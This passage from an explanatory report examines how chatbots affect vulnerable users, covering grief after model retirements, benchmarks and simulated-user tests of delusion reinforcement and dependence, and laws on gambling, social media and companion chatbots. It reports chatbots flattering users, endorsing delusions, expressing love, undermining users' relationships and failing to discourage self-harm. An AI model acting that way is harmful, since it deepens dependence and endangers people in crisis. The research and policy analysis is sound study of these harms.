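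OpenAI faced a similar reaction when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, and it soon brought the old model back for paying users. In January 2026, it gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). If that percentage refers to ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, it is about 800,000 people.

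The reaction was milder than at Replika. De Freitas describes a comparison of Reddit posts in which the Replika change led to more sadness and more talk of having lost the companion completely. After both changes, people who described the chatbot as a partner they were attached to were more likely to express poor mental health. Sudden changes therefore seem to harm mainly the people safety measures are meant to protect.

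People were also upset about losing a choice. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* describes a study of 1,482 posts protesting the loss of GPT-4o. About 27% showed emotional attachment, but the study attributed the collective protest mainly to the forced switch. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) analyzed a larger set of posts, in which users discussed the length of notice, the pace of the retirement and whether the replacement was ready. A company can improve all three without keeping a model forever.

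How an ending happens may affect how well people cope. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, analyzed posts from five Reddit communities about AI relationships. People who ended the relationship themselves showed a greater sense of closure, while those who thought a change might be reversible got stuck trying to fix their companion. This complicates the case for letting people restore an old version, which De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues expected to reduce mourning. The two ideas are compatible if the company says clearly what will happen. People can adjust more easily to an old version that will remain available, or one that will close on a fixed date, than to a companion that changes without explanation.

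Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose companions that would teach social skills and then say goodbye at the end of a planned lifespan. It isn't yet known whether this design would prevent grief or only determine when it happens. They also report that several users described Character.AI's ban on minors as "absolute hell", although they consider the ban necessary.

Replacing a model gradually can also be dangerous, because the old model may be less safe. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, ran 14 scripted emotional conversations five times each with GPT-4o and two newer OpenAI models, and had an AI system score the replies from 1 to 10. On recognizing a crisis, GPT-4o averaged 8.4 and GPT-5-mini 9.2. In a conversation with a minor who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored 3.6 in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. Letting attached users keep GPT-4o would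 have left them with the model that was worse at recognizing danger. However, GPT-5-mini was more willing to give advice better left to professionals.

Companies should therefore fix dangerous replies at once but change a chatbot's personality slowly and with notice. Since 2025, OpenAI has partly done this by rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models, so a user can keep a familiar model for everyday talk. But the manner of the replies may then change just when the user is most upset. It is easier to catch a problem before launch, when no users have grown attached to the model.

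### Everyone, or only flagged users?

Whether to apply a measure to everyone depends on how much it burdens the people who don't need it. Take the screening example from earlier, in which 3% of users are at risk and the screen catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Suppose a measure gives each at-risk user a benefit $b$ and costs each other user $c$. The average gain per user is

$$\text{flagged users only: } 0.024\,b-0.097\,c \qquad\qquad \text{everyone: } 0.03\,b-0.97\,c$$

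Applying the measure to flagged users does more good than harm if $b$ is more than about 4 times $c$. Extending the measure to everyone is better than applying it only to flagged users if $b$ is more than about 146 times $c$. This threshold is much higher because the extension reaches few additional at-risk users and burdens almost everybody else.

Every user should get a plain goodbye, and developers should leave thumbs-up ratings out of training on all personal conversations, because these measures hardly burden users. A strict time limit or a call to a relative is a real burden, so it makes sense only for people who have been flagged by screening or have asked for it. The calculation leaves out the loss of privacy from screening, which is a reason to prefer universal measures when the two options are close.

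Reducing warmth is the hardest case, because much of the harm falls on the people at risk. Someone who is housebound and has no close family may get real comfort from a chatbot, and the experiments on loneliness support this, at least for short-term relief. Telling her to see more people helps little if she has nobody to see. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes one user's comment that losing the old model "feels like losing a companion".

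This objection is a strong argument against making chatbots cold, but a chatbot can be kind without claiming to need the user. Keeman and Keeman found almost identical empathy scores for GPT-4o (8.7) and GPT-5-mini (8.8), although users had called the newer models cold. Those users may still have been right, because the researchers had instructed every model to be warm, and their scoring may have missed the humor or familiar manner that people valued. Still, the result suggests that better crisis detection doesn't require less empathy.

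OpenAI now lets users adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. This lets isolated people keep some of the warmth they liked, but those most prone to attachment may also choose the warmest setting. A reasonable compromise is to start everyone at a modest level, let adults raise it, and prohibit the chatbot from guilt-tripping users, feigning suffering or agreeing with delusions at any setting.

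## How can a chatbot be tested for its effect on the most vulnerable?

Companies can choose a safer design only if their tests detect harm to the people at risk, and a test that reports only an average usually won't. Trials can detect such harm if they recruit vulnerable people or are extremely large. Tests with simulated users are faster and can catch dangerous replies before launch, but nobody seems to have shown that chatbots that score better on these tests harm fewer people.

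### How an average hides serious harm

Suppose a chatbot lowers the well-being of 5% of its users by half a standard deviation and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is then 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 standard deviations, which looks like nothing. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of $d$ standard deviations, a trial that compares users with non-users needs about

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}\approx\frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

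people in each group. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Because $d$ is squared, an effect one-twentieth the size takes 400 times as many people:

| Who takes part | Share who are vulnerable | Average effect | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 5% | 0.025 | about 25,000 |
| Users flagged by an imperfect screen | 30% | 0.15 | about 700 |
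| Vulnerable users only | 100% | 0.5 | 63 |

The middle row assumes a screen that catches 80% of vulnerable users and wrongly flags 10% of the others, as in the earlier examples. Even a screen this poor would let a trial be about 35 times smaller.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues could easily have missed harm of this kind, because an average effect of 0.025 is well within its ±0.05 margin of error for emotional health.

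To show that a chatbot harms vulnerable people more than others, researchers need to compare four groups (vulnerable people with and without the chatbot, and other people with and without it). In this example, each group needs about 126 people.

Few academics could recruit 50,000 people, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could. Meta, for example, could add a few questions about sleep, mood and time with friends to its randomized tests of chatbot characters, and repeat them over several months.

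### What can researchers ask of vulnerable people?

Ethics rules allow researchers to recruit vulnerable people but limit the risks those people can face. In the United States, the rules for federally funded research require an ethics board to check that researchers have minimized the risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits. The board must also check that the study has extra safeguards for people who are easily pressured or have trouble making decisions. Children generally need a parent's permission as well as their own agreement. A company's privately funded product tests usually fall outside these rules.

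An ethics board would be unlikely to let researchers give suicidal people a chatbot trained to agree with them. But it might well let them recruit people who already talk to a companion chatbot for hours a day and randomly give half of them a version that flatters less and doesn't try to keep them from ending a conversation. Nobody would face much more risk than before, and if the people with the changed version ended up better off than the rest, the original was probably harming some of its users.

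Kirk and colleagues obtained ethics approval and informed consent, monitored participants throughout and kept conversations to five to ten minutes. Suh and colleagues contacted only people who had agreed to hear from researchers again, and asked for new consent before linking their new answers to their earlier ones. Nguyen and colleagues analyzed donated companion chats with models on their own computers, so that no AI company received them, and paraphrased the quotations they published. A trial with people at high risk would need further safeguards, such as a clinician on call and a rule for stopping early. It should also offer support afterwards, since losing the chatbot may upset people.

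### The people who drop out

Trials tend to lose some of the people they most need to study. In the one-year study by Suh and colleagues, the published percentages imply that about a third of participants with a mental health condition dropped out (26 of 80), compared with 13% of those without one (9 of 69). Dropouts also tended to be younger and more impulsive, but they had not differed noticeably from other participants in their motives for using AI or in how dependent on it they felt. Whether they went on to have more problematic use is unknown.

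Even low dropout can matter when few people are vulnerable. Kirk and colleagues kept 89% of those who signed up, which is very good for a month of daily tasks, but the 11% they lost is more than twice the 5% who are vulnerable in the example. If half of the vulnerable people leave, along with a tenth of everyone else, vulnerable people make up only 2.8% of those who remain, and the average harm shrinks from 0.025 to about 0.014. Detecting an effect that small would take about 78,000 people per group.

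Researchers can reduce the problem by asking dropouts one or two questions about why they left. They can also report dropout separately for each version of the chatbot and calculate how the result would change if everyone who left had done badly.

### Simulated users

Because trials are slow, much testing now uses simulated users. One language model plays a vulnerable person, the chatbot replies, and another model grades the replies. A developer can run thousands of these conversations before launch without putting anyone at risk.

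In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) combined five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis and fear of abandonment, with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or help with something risky. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times with nine chatbots, for up to ten exchanges. A judge model rated how concerning the chatbot's behavior was, from 1 to 10. Behavior was rated most concerning with users who had psychosis or mania, and ratings rose as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an average of 1.0, followed by GPT-5 with 3.0. Grok 4 did worst.

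Simulated healthy users who wanted the same things got safer replies. The method can therefore detect problems specific to vulnerable users, which the standard tests in Williams and colleagues' experiment often missed. But the scores depend partly on which models play the user and the judge. When GPT-5 replaced Anthropic's models in both roles, Claude's score rose from 1.0 to 1.9.

"Clinically validated" here means that the researchers compared the judge's ratings with those of 27 clinicians. The correlation was 0.49, while the clinicians' ratings had a correlation of only 0.41 with one another. The judge is about as reliable as a single clinician, but the comparison doesn't show that users of a chatbot with a worse score come to more harm.

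Spiral-Bench, created by the AI researcher Sam Paech, tests how strongly chatbots reinforce delusional thinking. A model called Kimi-K2 plays a trusting "seeker" in 30 conversations of 20 turns each, according to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*. The article reports that in 2025, GPT-5 and o3 scored above 86, where higher is safer, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4. The tested models are now old, and the scores measure how they treated an invented character, not their effect on real users.

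Simulated users may not behave like real people. *SimAI* (2026) tested three chatbots with 42 simulated users but leaves open whether its safety findings hold for real conversations. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) describes a way to compare simulated conversations with real ones and warns that poor simulations can lead to invalid conclusions.

Test results can also depend on how researchers connect to the chatbot. Most automated tests use the API, the connection meant for software developers, rather than the app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested ChatGPT both ways in 56 conversations of 20 turns and found large differences in behavior. A good score through the API may therefore not apply to the app.

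### Replaying conversations that went wrong

*DelusionEval* replays real chats from people who became deluded, rather than using invented users. It takes passages of up to 20 messages, stops at each message from the user and has a newer model write the reply. The share of delusional replies, such as those endorsing a false belief, ranged from 11% for GPT-5.4-mini to 70% for a version of Grok 4.20.

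The figure for the original chats was 86%, but comparing new models with that figure exaggerates their progress because the researchers deliberately chose harmful passages. GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, scored 50% when it answered the same messages again.

A model can also do well on one measure and badly on another. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, gave delusional replies only about 13% of the time. But when users talked about harming themselves or others, it discouraged them in just 5% of cases, compared with 63% for GPT-5.4.

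Long conversations can make a chatbot less safe. When the researchers put 350 earlier messages in front of a passage, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) found more mixed results across five models. With a longer delusional history, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to get worse, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly. That study gave every model the same steadily escalating conversation, which may have made the danger easier to recognize than in real chats. Even a history of 350 messages is short compared with those of the people most affected. The 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues collected averaged about 20,000 messages each, counting both sides.

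Of these tests, *DelusionEval* is the most closely connected to real harm, because it replays conversations with people who were harmed. But it can't show that a newer model would have prevented the harm. The people in the replayed conversations were responding to the old chatbot, and they might have written something else after a better reply.

### Benchmarks of companion-like behavior

Other tests measure how much a chatbot encourages companionship. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) wrote 368 prompts for *INTIMA* and classed each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining boundaries or neutral. Replies that reinforced companionship were much more common in all the models tested, including o3-mini and Claude-4. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reused the benchmark's categories to rate replies to personal disclosures, with three AI judges instead of one. All three gave different ratings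 in only about 1.6% of cases, but consistent ratings don't show that the behavior hurts anyone.

In a trial by Kirk and colleagues, similar behavior made real people more attached without worsening their emotional health on average. This is some indirect evidence that a high score for companion-like behavior may be a better warning of attachment than of other harms.

Newer models still show much of this behavior when users push for it. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The part on emotional dependence tests for 12 harmful behaviors, such as expressing love or undermining the user's other relationships. On average, the models avoided the tested behavior in only 35% of conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, at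 60%. The simulated users had instructions to persist and change tactics, so these rates don't describe everyday use. The conversations also lasted six turns at most, so they can't show how dependence builds up.

The same benchmark compares simulated teenagers with simulated adults. On emotional dependence, models showed the desired behaviors in 58.9% of conversations with teenagers and 66.7% with adults. The researchers treat this as a concern, but the comparison covers only three behaviors and 90 conversations per age group. The gap is seven conversations and could easily be chance.

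Human experts agreed with the benchmark's AI judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. As with the other tests, this checks the grading but not whether the graded behavior harms people.

### Taking the user's circumstances into account

Advice that is safe for one person can be dangerous for another. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ordinary questions about health and money. An AI judge rated each answer's safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a user whose circumstances it knew. For highly vulnerable users, such as people with low incomes, heavy debts and little support, the rating fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the judge knew their circumstances.

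The researchers then included some of the same facts in the questions they gave the chatbots. Five facts about a highly vulnerable user raised the rating only to almost 4. The facts users said they would mention were nearly the same as those professionals considered most relevant, so users' choice of what to leave out was not the main problem. However, the researchers did not check the AI judge against human experts, so the exact scores are uncertain.

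A newer study, *Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), found a larger benefit from disclosure. It gave three models 97 questions from an online eating disorder forum, either alone or with a short biography of the user. High-risk answers were about twice as common without a biography, even though many questions contained hints of an eating disorder. When a biography mentioned the disorder, safety scores rose by 10 to 14 points out of 100. Answers also varied with the user's race, gender and especially body size, consistent with the stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin white women.

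A developer should therefore ask each question both with and without the user's circumstances. Testing only with full disclosure would make a chatbot look safer than it is for people who don't know they are ill or don't say so. Both studies graded answers and did not follow anyone who acted on them.

### Watching real conversations

Companies can also monitor what their users write, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for the counts discussed earlier. This is the only method that covers real users on a large scale, and it can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for. User ratings are less reliable. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave high ratings to conversations that risked distorting their judgment. According to The Decoder, ratings fell below average once people seemed to have acted on the result, except among those who had adopted false beliefs. Complaints can alert a company to some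 harms after the fact, but probably not to delusions.

Monitoring misses whatever people don't type. Someone who stops using a chatbot because they are in the hospital looks the same as someone who got bored. Neither company published a check of its counts against users' later health. Nguyen and colleagues compared signs of overreliance with signs of harm, but they judged both from the same chats. The signs of overreliance appeared in only 9.8% of users' messages, so a monitor that samples a few messages per person would miss many of these signs.

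A company could test its warning signs by inviting users to fill in a health questionnaire every few months and let researchers link the answers to their chats. If flagged users didn't do worse than similar unflagged users, the warning signs would be of little use.

### What a company should report

An adequate report would give results separately for people with a psychiatric history, people with little support, minors and people who use the chatbot for companionship. The company should choose these groups before it sees the data, to limit chance findings. For each group, it should report how many people dropped out and how large a harm the test could have missed.

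The company would also report results for the heaviest 1% and 5% of users, ranked by their use before the test began. Ranking them afterwards would be misleading, because a more compelling version changes who the heavy users are. The company should test the actual app in conversations of several hundred messages or more, with memory turned on, and report whether replies get worse as the conversations go on.

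Outside researchers need data to check any of this, and they mostly lack it. A Carnegie Mellon University team is studying court documents and simulated conversations partly because real chats are private, according to *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026). Publishing chats could expose the people in them. *DelusionEval* omits its longer passages because identifying details could not be reliably removed. A company could instead let approved researchers analyze consenting users' chats on a secure system and take away only the results. Kempermann and colleagues (2025) noted that the European Union's Digital Services Act could require access for vetted researchers if regulators classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine.

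## Who should be kept out by law, and do restrictions work?

Laws that remove or weaken a harmful product have a better record than laws that keep particular people away from it. Gambling fell after Norway removed its slot machines, while most Australian children still use the social media platforms that were supposed to close their accounts. The comparison is slightly unfair because a government can physically remove slot machines but not apps. Most new chatbot laws protect minors and people who mention suicide, but do much less for adults who become dependent or develop delusions.

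### Norway's slot machines

In 2001, Norway had about 19,000 slot machines, many of them in shops and bus stations. The government stopped them from taking banknotes in 2006 and removed them all in mid-2007. In telephone surveys of about 28,000 people, the share who had played a machine in the past year fell from 18.7% in 2005–2007 to 1.5% in 2008–2013 (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021, *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation*).

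The share of people who gambled on anything fell from 82.1% to 76.3%, which would not have happened if players had simply moved to other games. Gambling on foreign websites rose only from 3.6% to 4.2%, and gambling in bingo halls from 1.7% to 2.3%. Few of the people contacted for these surveys took part, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a drop from 18.7% to 1.5% is too large for low participation to explain.

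Harm might not fall even if fewer people gamble, because those with the worst problems might be the ones who keep gambling. A study of 1,293 former machine players, *Gambling Behaviour and the Prevalence of Gambling Problems in Adult EGM Gamblers* (2009), found that they gambled less often and had fewer problems after the ban. But the Norwegian research institute SINTEF found that about half of the slot machine users it followed cut down sharply or stopped, while the other half gambled as much as before or more. Some of the improvement would probably have happened without the ban, because many people stop having a gambling problem from one year to the next.

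South Dakota shut down its gambling machines for three months and then turned them back on. According to *Using the Synthetic Control Method*, a study of gambling bans and crime that reviews earlier closures, the number of people seeking help or treatment there fell rapidly during the shutdown. It rose again when the machines came back, though not to its old level, and spontaneous recovery wouldn't explain that rise.

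Removing only some machines seems to do much less. The same review reports that after South Australia removed 2,168 machines, only 7.5% of 400 people surveyed said they had changed their gambling, including about 6% who played less. Presumably the others found an available machine nearby.

Norway's ban was also temporary. From 2009, the state operator brought in about a fifth as many machines, which worked only with a personal card and enforced a maximum loss. Players could set lower limits or bar themselves. Participation stayed at about 1.6%, so Norway's lasting policy has been to offer fewer, safer machines rather than to prohibit them.

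### Smaller stakes

Britain has mostly kept its machines and limited what people can bet on them. It started in 2015 with a mild restriction, requiring anyone who wanted to stake more than £50 a spin on a betting-shop machine to use a loyalty card or pay at the counter. GambleAware's *FOBT £50 regulation analysis* reports that this had not necessarily reduced harm.

In 2019, the government cut the maximum stake on these machines from £100 to £2. The University of Birmingham reports that the machines' takings fell by 45% and that harm fell as a result, but it gives no measurement of the harm. The Independent pointed out that the new limit applied to only one of the two types of game on the machines, so people could still lose money quickly without leaving their seats.

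In 2025, the UK government capped stakes on online slots at £5 a spin for adults aged 25 and over and £2 for those aged 18 to 24. It chose the lower limit because young adults have higher rates of gambling harm and may be more willing to take risks. The rule is unusual because it gives a vulnerable group a weaker version of the product instead of excluding them.

The first figures are not encouraging. The Gambling Commission's *Market impact data on gambling behaviour* (2026) compares the last quarter of 2025 with the same quarter of 2024. Operators' slots revenue after winnings rose 10% to £788 million and active accounts rose 5%, so the average account lost roughly 5% more. Sessions longer than an hour fell 16%, but a couple of operators had changed how they measure sessions.

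These totals can't show whether the cap protected the people it was meant for. Someone who used to stake £20 a spin might now lose far less while millions of ordinary players lose slightly more. Revenue might also have risen faster without the cap. The Gambling Commission expects early findings from an evaluation by the end of 2026.

There is some direct evidence that stake limits can change behavior. *The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling*, a review, describes a study of three changes to gambling machines. Only one, a $1 maximum bet, looked likely to reduce harm. People on machines with that limit played for less time, made fewer bets and lost less money. The study included too few problem gamblers to test the effect on them separately.

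### People who ask to be shut out

Self-exclusion schemes bar only people who ask to be barred. They have a moderate effect, according to one of the reviews that Clune and colleagues summarize, but very little is known about their long-term effects. As with other voluntary measures, people who sign up already want to stop, so some might have cut down without the scheme.

How well self-exclusion works depends a great deal on how many operators it covers. In 2019, The Independent reported a complaint that British self-exclusion was almost useless because gamblers could so easily switch to another company. Since 2020, every licensed online operator in Britain has had to join GamStop, which blocks a person from all of them after a single request, though the person can still use unlicensed sites.

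### Belgium's loot boxes

Belgium's gambling regulator decided in 2018 that paid loot boxes were gambling under existing law and threatened to prosecute companies that sold them without a license. Some large companies complied. PCGamesN reports that EA removed loot boxes from its FIFA games in Belgium and that Activision Blizzard did not release *Diablo Immortal* there.

Most companies did not comply with Belgium's ban on loot boxes. Xiao (2023), in *Breaking Ban*, checked the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium and found that 82% still made money from randomized purchases, as did 80.2% of the games rated suitable for children aged 12 and over. Games that ignored the law could replace those that responsible companies had withdrawn, and parents might wrongly assume that their children were safe. In 2025, companies were still advertising such games to Belgians, according to *Video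 games with illegal loot boxes are widely advertised on social media*.

Xiao also got around the technical blocks of companies that had complied, and expects the most dedicated players to do the same. Those players are likely to be the biggest spenders and the most vulnerable. Xiao therefore advises other countries against a blanket ban. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from a ban that Belgium hardly enforced, but the case does show that restricting a product works no better than restricting who can use it if nobody enforces the rule.

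Other countries have tied their newer rules to age. Brazil's 2025 law on children's online safety bans loot boxes in games that minors are likely to play. Since September 2024, Australia has rated new games with paid loot boxes at least M, an advisory rating for players 15 and over.

### Australia's under-16 ban after three months

Since 10 December 2025, platforms such as Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop Australians under 16 from having accounts. Children and parents face no penalties. Social Media Today reported that platforms soon removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts.

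The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the ban and again about three months into it. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, but the share who used a restricted platform fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%, because many platforms work without an account. About 13% of the children lost or gave up all their accounts, but most of these kept watching without one. Only 3% of all the children had given up both their accounts and the platforms.

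The survey has no comparison group, so some of the change may have other causes. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, ran a cleaner test by comparing teenagers just under 16 with those just over 16. The two groups are much alike, except that the ban applies only to the younger one. If the ban works, social media use should jump at the sixteenth birthday. Among 408 adolescents, there was no clear jump in daily use or time spent, and more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms.

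However, this study could have missed a useful effect because the team planned for only enough participants to detect a very large gap in daily use, of 45 percentage points. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15, but rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16. A 16-year-old whose younger friends have left an app may also use it less, which would narrow the gap between the two groups.

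The ban has been weakly enforced so far, so its results reveal more about weak enforcement than about the effect of keeping children off platforms. Half of the children who still had accounts (50.2%) told the eSafety Commissioner's researchers that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. The Commissioner enforces the law and has an interest in blaming the platforms, but these are the children's own answers. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports that five platforms are under investigation and that the government plans to double the maximum fine to A$99 million.

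The ban has had some early side effects. Children used messaging services and online games more often. The share of parents who didn't know that their child had used social media in the past month rose from 23.3% to 33.3%, which is worrying if children in trouble are now less likely to tell an adult. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports that the survey has so far found no statistically significant change in children's use of AI chatbots, despite fears that it would rise.

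The most hopeful result is that the share of children who agreed that most kids their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%. A ban that changes what children see as normal could eventually help more than asking them to quit one at a time. This argument is much weaker for chatbots, because a teenager who gives up a companion app doesn't lose touch with classmates.

### What the chatbot laws cover

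Few of the rules for chatbots copy Norway. Most require warnings, responses to crises, or separate treatment for minors:

| Rule | Whom it protects | What triggers it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 (applies since February 2025) | People who are vulnerable because of age, disability or social or economic situation | Exploiting the vulnerability in a way likely to cause significant harm | Does not name loneliness, grief or dependence |
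| New York's companion law (November 2025) | All users | Signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm; each three hours of continued use | Dependence and delusions |
| California's SB 243 (January 2026) | All users, with extra duties toward known minors | Suicide or self-harm; for minors, also sexual content and each three hours of use | Dependence and delusions |
| China's rules on human-like AI (December 2025 draft) | All users, with extra duties toward minors and older people | Signs of dependence or extreme emotion; two hours of continuous use; talk of suicide | No clear threshold for dependence |
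| Australian industry codes (March 2026) | Minors | Sexual content and material on suicide, self-harm or disordered eating | Adults; attachment without such content |
| GUARD Act (US bill, as introduced in October 2025) | Minors | Being under 18 | Dependent or deluded adults |

The European rule comes closest to addressing chatbots that exploit susceptible users, but it is hard to apply. Suppose a companion app persuades a woman with dementia to spend her savings on gifts for it. A regulator would have to show that she was vulnerable for one of the listed reasons, that the system exploited this, that it materially distorted her behavior, and that it caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. The regulator would not have to show that the company intended any of this, because the effect is enough. Under the act's introductory text, harm can also build up over time, as it might over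 months of conversation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

Other adults would have a weaker claim. The act's definition of disability comes from a law about long-term impairments, so a man in his first manic episode might not qualify. Its examples of a vulnerable social or economic situation are extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority. A lawyer could argue that severe isolation also counts, but the text is unclear. The company would hold most of the evidence in its chat logs and training records.

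### American rules

California's SB 243 and New York's law both require companion chatbot operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. Operators in New York must also tell every user, at the start and at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a human. In California, operators must tell adults this only if a reasonable person could be misled, but they must remind users they know are minors every three hours and also suggest a break.

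Very few young people will see that reminder. Even the heaviest user in Maheux and colleagues' phone records averaged less than three hours a day on AI apps. The two US laws also do little for people who are attached to a chatbot despite knowing it is a machine.

An earlier version of SB 243 would have restricted unpredictable rewards meant to increase engagement, but legislators removed that part. The remaining provisions mostly cover what a chatbot discloses and how it handles a crisis, rather than what it is trained to maximize. The extra duties toward minors apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, which gives companies a reason not to find out whether a user is one. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so enforcement doesn't depend entirely on a regulator.

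Both laws sensibly define AI companions by what they do rather than how companies market them, since people often seek companionship from general-purpose assistants. California's definition covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, with exceptions for uses such as customer service, so it could plausibly include ChatGPT.

Some politicians want stricter limits. California's legislature passed a second bill in 2025 that would have kept minors from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he was concerned that it could amount to a total ban for minors. In Congress, the GUARD Act as introduced would bar minors from AI companions and require chatbot companies to verify every user's age. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies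 to explain how they test companion chatbots, make money from engagement and limit harm to children. The orders were not findings of wrongdoing.

### China, Australia and Britain

The draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 is the only one of these texts that deals directly with dependence. It forbids companies from designing chatbots to replace social contact or induce dependence. Companies must watch for signs of dependence and step in, remind users to take a break after two hours, and let them leave without obstruction. If someone explicitly threatens suicide, a human must take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Minors need a guardian's consent to use chatbots for emotional companionship. Companies must encourage older users to name an emergency contact, and may not offer them a chatbot that imitates their relatives.

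The draft covers far more vulnerable adults than the American laws do, but it considerably reduces privacy, because detecting dependence requires monitoring people's emotions. False alarms will also outnumber real cases if the problem is rare. The draft applies in a country where the state censors what chatbots may say and can demand their records. The ban on imitating relatives might protect a confused widower from believing that his wife is alive, but it would also deny the service to someone who understands it and finds it comforting.

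Australia's ban on social media accounts doesn't list any AI companion as a restricted platform. Separate industry codes require companion chatbots to keep minors away from sexual content and material that encourages self-harm. A chatbot could comply with these codes and still tell a lonely 14-year-old every night that nobody else understands her. In October 2025, the eSafety Commissioner demanded safety information from four companion companies, including Character.AI and Chai.

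Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots that search the web or let users share content with one another, but not every chatbot that only talks to one person. The government said in February 2026 that it would close this gap. Barnes and colleagues note that in June the government announced plans to stop social media platforms from serving under-16s. The act concerns illegal and harmful content, so extending it to more chatbots wouldn't by itself make emotional dependence a regulated harm.

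### Character.AI and under-18s

The largest experiment in excluding minors from AI companions was a company's decision rather than a law. In October 2025, Character.AI, facing lawsuits that included the Setzer case, announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s. It first limited them to two hours a day, then closed the feature to them in late November. They could still make stories and videos with its characters. The company announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, and in early December a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company says that under-18s' accounts and data will not be transferred.

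No published study seems to have followed the teenagers who lost access. Some may have slept more, and others may have moved to an app with fewer safeguards or lied about their age. To find out, researchers would need to have measured the teenagers' sleep, mood and friendships before the change and compared them with those of similar teenagers who had used a different app.

### How well do age checks work?

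Any rule for minors depends on knowing who is a minor, and the Australian experience shows how badly this can go. Among the children who kept their accounts, the Commissioner's survey found several overlapping reasons:

| Reason for still having an account | Share of children |
|---|---|
| Platform had not yet asked for their age to be confirmed | 50.2% |
| Account listed an age of 16 or over | 37.1% |
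| Age check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
| Used another trick, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
| A parent helped | 10.9% |
| Used a VPN, which can hide a user's location | 7.4% |

The 18.2% comes from a survey of children who still had an account, so it leaves out everyone whom a check correctly caught and is not an error rate. AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) describes a market-research survey that comes closer to measuring one. Only 31% of children in that survey had ever had a face scan, and close to half of those said they could pass as over 16. Children may exaggerate this, but even half that failure rate would be high for a safety measure.

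Stricter age checks keep out more minors but also block more adults. Suppose a companion app has a million users, a tenth of them minors, and its check wrongly passes 20% of minors and wrongly rejects 5% of adults. Then 20,000 minors get in, and 45,000 adults, more than a third of everyone rejected, have to prove their age some other way or leave. Isolated adults who rely on the app might be especially reluctant to upload a passport.

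Users would have good reason to hesitate before uploading an ID. In October 2025, Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users from a contractor. Many of those users had sent them in to appeal a decision about their age. A leak from a companion app would be worse, because it could connect a name and face to sexual role-play or suicidal thoughts. A safer design would have a separate service check the document, tell the app only that the user is over 18, and delete the rest. Companies can also estimate age from how people write, but that requires analyzing private conversations.

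The teenagers most attached to a chatbot may also be the most likely to evade a ban. Xiao expects this of the most dedicated loot box players, and the motive is similar. Suppose the most attached 5% of teenage users suffer 60% of the harm. If a ban drives away half of the other users but only a tenth of this group, the number of users falls by 48% but the harm falls by only about 26%. Judging the ban by the number of closed accounts would make it look nearly twice as effective as it was.

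A little evidence from social media weighs against this fear. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, asked young Australians just before the ban what they would do. Three-quarters of the social media users intended to continue, and 35% meant to find a way to keep using an account. Those with more anxiety or depression were about as likely to say they would comply as those with less. The study measured intentions rather than behavior, and its sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

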